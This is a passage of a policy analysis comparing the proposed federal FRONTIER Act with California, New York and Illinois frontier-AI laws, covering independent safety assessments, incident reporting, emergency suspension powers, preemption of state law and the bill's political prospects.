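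| False statements | Any materially false statement about catastrophic risk | Mainly knowing ones in transparency reports, and material ones in the reports very large developers file after an assessment |
| Power to stop a model | No express power | The commerce secretary can issue an emergency order |
| Whistleblower protection | California and Illinois | None |
| Maximum ordinary penalty | $1 million per violation, or $3 million for repeats in New York and Illinois | $1 million per violation, with each day counted separately |

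The two revenue tests would cover different companies. A laboratory that belongs to a large retailer and spends only $300 million on AI in three years would be a large developer under state law but not under the federal bill. An independent laboratory with $100 million in revenue and $2 billion in spending would be a large developer only under the federal bill.

The biggest change is that very large developers would have to hire an organisation licensed by the Commerce Department to judge whether their safety measures were good enough, not just whether they had followed their own rules. This would apply to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years.

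The test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose an assessor gives a model a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion:

0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

On this simple reading, the model passes if the assessor expects $20 billion in benefits. Many people would want a stricter test, especially if the benefits went mostly to the company and its customers while everyone shared the danger.

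A failing grade also wouldn't automatically stop anything. The company would have to explain how it planned to respond, and the assessor would give an opinion on the plan, but the bill doesn't expressly require the company to make the recommended changes. The commerce secretary could suspend a model only after finding an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional suspension could last up to 45 days, and a final one 90 days at a time. Breaking an emergency order could cost $10 million a day, and anyone who did so wilfully could go to prison.

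The incident rule would fill the gap that the Hugging Face attack exposed. Under the federal bill, OpenAI would have had to report losing control of its models in that attack, even though nobody was hurt. Since OpenAI says it discovered its role on 20 July, the report would have been due by 23 July at the latest. Representative Erin Houchin, a co-sponsor, said that this kind of incident "shouldn't stay behind closed doors" (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). But developers would send their reports confidentially, and Congress would receive only anonymised summaries, so the public might still have had to wait for Hugging Face's announcement.

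### Which state powers would end

The FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for outside audits, incident reporting and disclosures about catastrophic risk. Those areas cover nearly everything that SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 require. New York's DIGIT would have little left to regulate, and California couldn't require the independent testing that Governor Newsom proposed in November.

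California might argue that the duties in SB 53 aren't "new", because they existed before the federal law. This argument would probably fail, because the federal bill also bars states from enforcing such laws and its sponsors said they wanted one uniform national standard.

The bill could also leave a gap between state and federal rules, because its ban on state rules has no delayed start date, while the federal duty to publish a framework would begin a year after the bill became law. If the president signed it on 1 March 2027, California could lose the power to enforce frameworks that day, and no federal rule would require a framework until 1 March 2028.

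States would keep their general laws and their rules on child protection, government purchasing, and the people and businesses that use AI. California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack would therefore probably survive, since it relies on consumer protection and nuisance law. The whistleblower protections would probably survive too, because they concern what employees disclose rather than what developers do.

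Tougher state laws that directly limit what a company may release might also survive, because the three areas don't clearly include such limits. New York could arguably bring back the ban on unreasonably dangerous models that it dropped in 2026, even though it couldn't require a company to publish a test result. Companies would certainly contest this in court.

In return, any state attorney general could opt in to receive the confidential incident reports and internal-use summaries, which California's attorney general doesn't automatically get today. Any of them, including Texas's, could also sue under the federal law, but a state's case would have to wait if the US attorney general sued over the same violation.

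### Federal substitutes the states already accept

The state laws themselves let developers follow certain federal rules in place of state ones. Under SB 53, once Cal OES approves a federal incident-reporting rule as strict enough, a developer can choose to follow it instead of the state's. If the developer then breaks the federal rule, it has violated SB 53, so California's attorney general can still seek a penalty.

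New York has a similar arrangement, and Illinois would accept a federal replacement for its whole act if it included independent audits.

The FRONTIER Act's reporting rule would probably qualify in all three states, because it covers more incidents and has a 72-hour deadline. Its yearly audit might also meet Illinois's requirement. Unlike preemption, this arrangement would let each state decide whether the federal rule was good enough, and return to its own rule if Congress or the Commerce Department weakened the federal one.

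### The case for one rule and the case for several

A model released in California is available in Ohio the same day, so its dangers reach Ohio too. The federal government also has nuclear and biological weapons experts with access to classified information, which no state agency can match. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that even Fiefia, the Utah legislator, thinks the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines.

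Companies also want consistent rules across states. On the same panel, Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a technology trade group, warned that states could define AI products differently and that the costs would fall hardest on smaller businesses. That concern is reasonable for state AI laws in general, but it is weaker for the three frontier laws because they place most of their duties on companies with more than $500 million in revenue.

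The trade group CCIA estimates that preempting state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Most of that is extra tax revenue from faster AI adoption, and the figure depends on the group's own assumptions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The estimate covers all kinds of state AI laws, so it is almost no help in estimating the cost of the three frontier AI transparency laws.

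Supporters of state laws answer that Congress has moved more slowly than the technology. Fiefia called states "laboratories of democracy", and the FRONTIER Act is decent evidence for his view, since its sponsors could borrow an audit clause that Illinois had already written. If Congress had preempted the field in 2025, that clause might not exist. But no Illinois audit has happened yet, so Congress would be copying the clause before seeing how it works in practice.

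A permanent national rule would also be hard to correct if it proved weak. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, considered the June draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI, but thought its sweeping preemption made it harmful overall. The bill introduced in July partly addresses this objection by preempting fewer subjects.

### A floor instead of a ceiling

Trahan has since moved towards the critics. On 19 November she outlined a revision that would make the federal law a minimum standard and leave more protective state laws in place. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Who Determines the Rules, Who Pays for the Infrastructure?* (2026), it would also let federal officials order a developer to correct inadequate safeguards, which would fix the bill's lack of a duty to act on a bad assessment. The full text hadn't appeared by the end of the month.

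A federal floor would let states keep experimenting, but companies would lose some of the uniformity they want, and someone would have to decide which laws are "more protective". If a state required a one-paragraph report within 24 hours and the federal rule required a detailed one within 72 hours, either could be considered stricter.

The same article describes a more radical proposal, Representative Pramila Jayapal's National AI Charter Act. AI companies would need federal charters, renewable every ten years, and Congress would have to approve the charters of companies valued at $1 billion or more. High-risk systems would be tested in isolated government facilities before release.

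In September, the FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee, and Obernolte hoped for a hearing in November. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Obernolte hadn't signed on to Trahan's changes and that she may go ahead without him. If Congress doesn't pass the bill before the new session begins on 3 January 2027, somebody will have to reintroduce it.

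Democrats will then control both chambers, which favours the floor version. They will have 56 seats in the Senate, where most bills need 60 votes to advance, so they would need at least four Republican votes. They would also need Trump's signature or a two-thirds majority in each chamber to override his veto. His 2025 order calls for a "minimally burdensome" national standard that forbids conflicting state laws.
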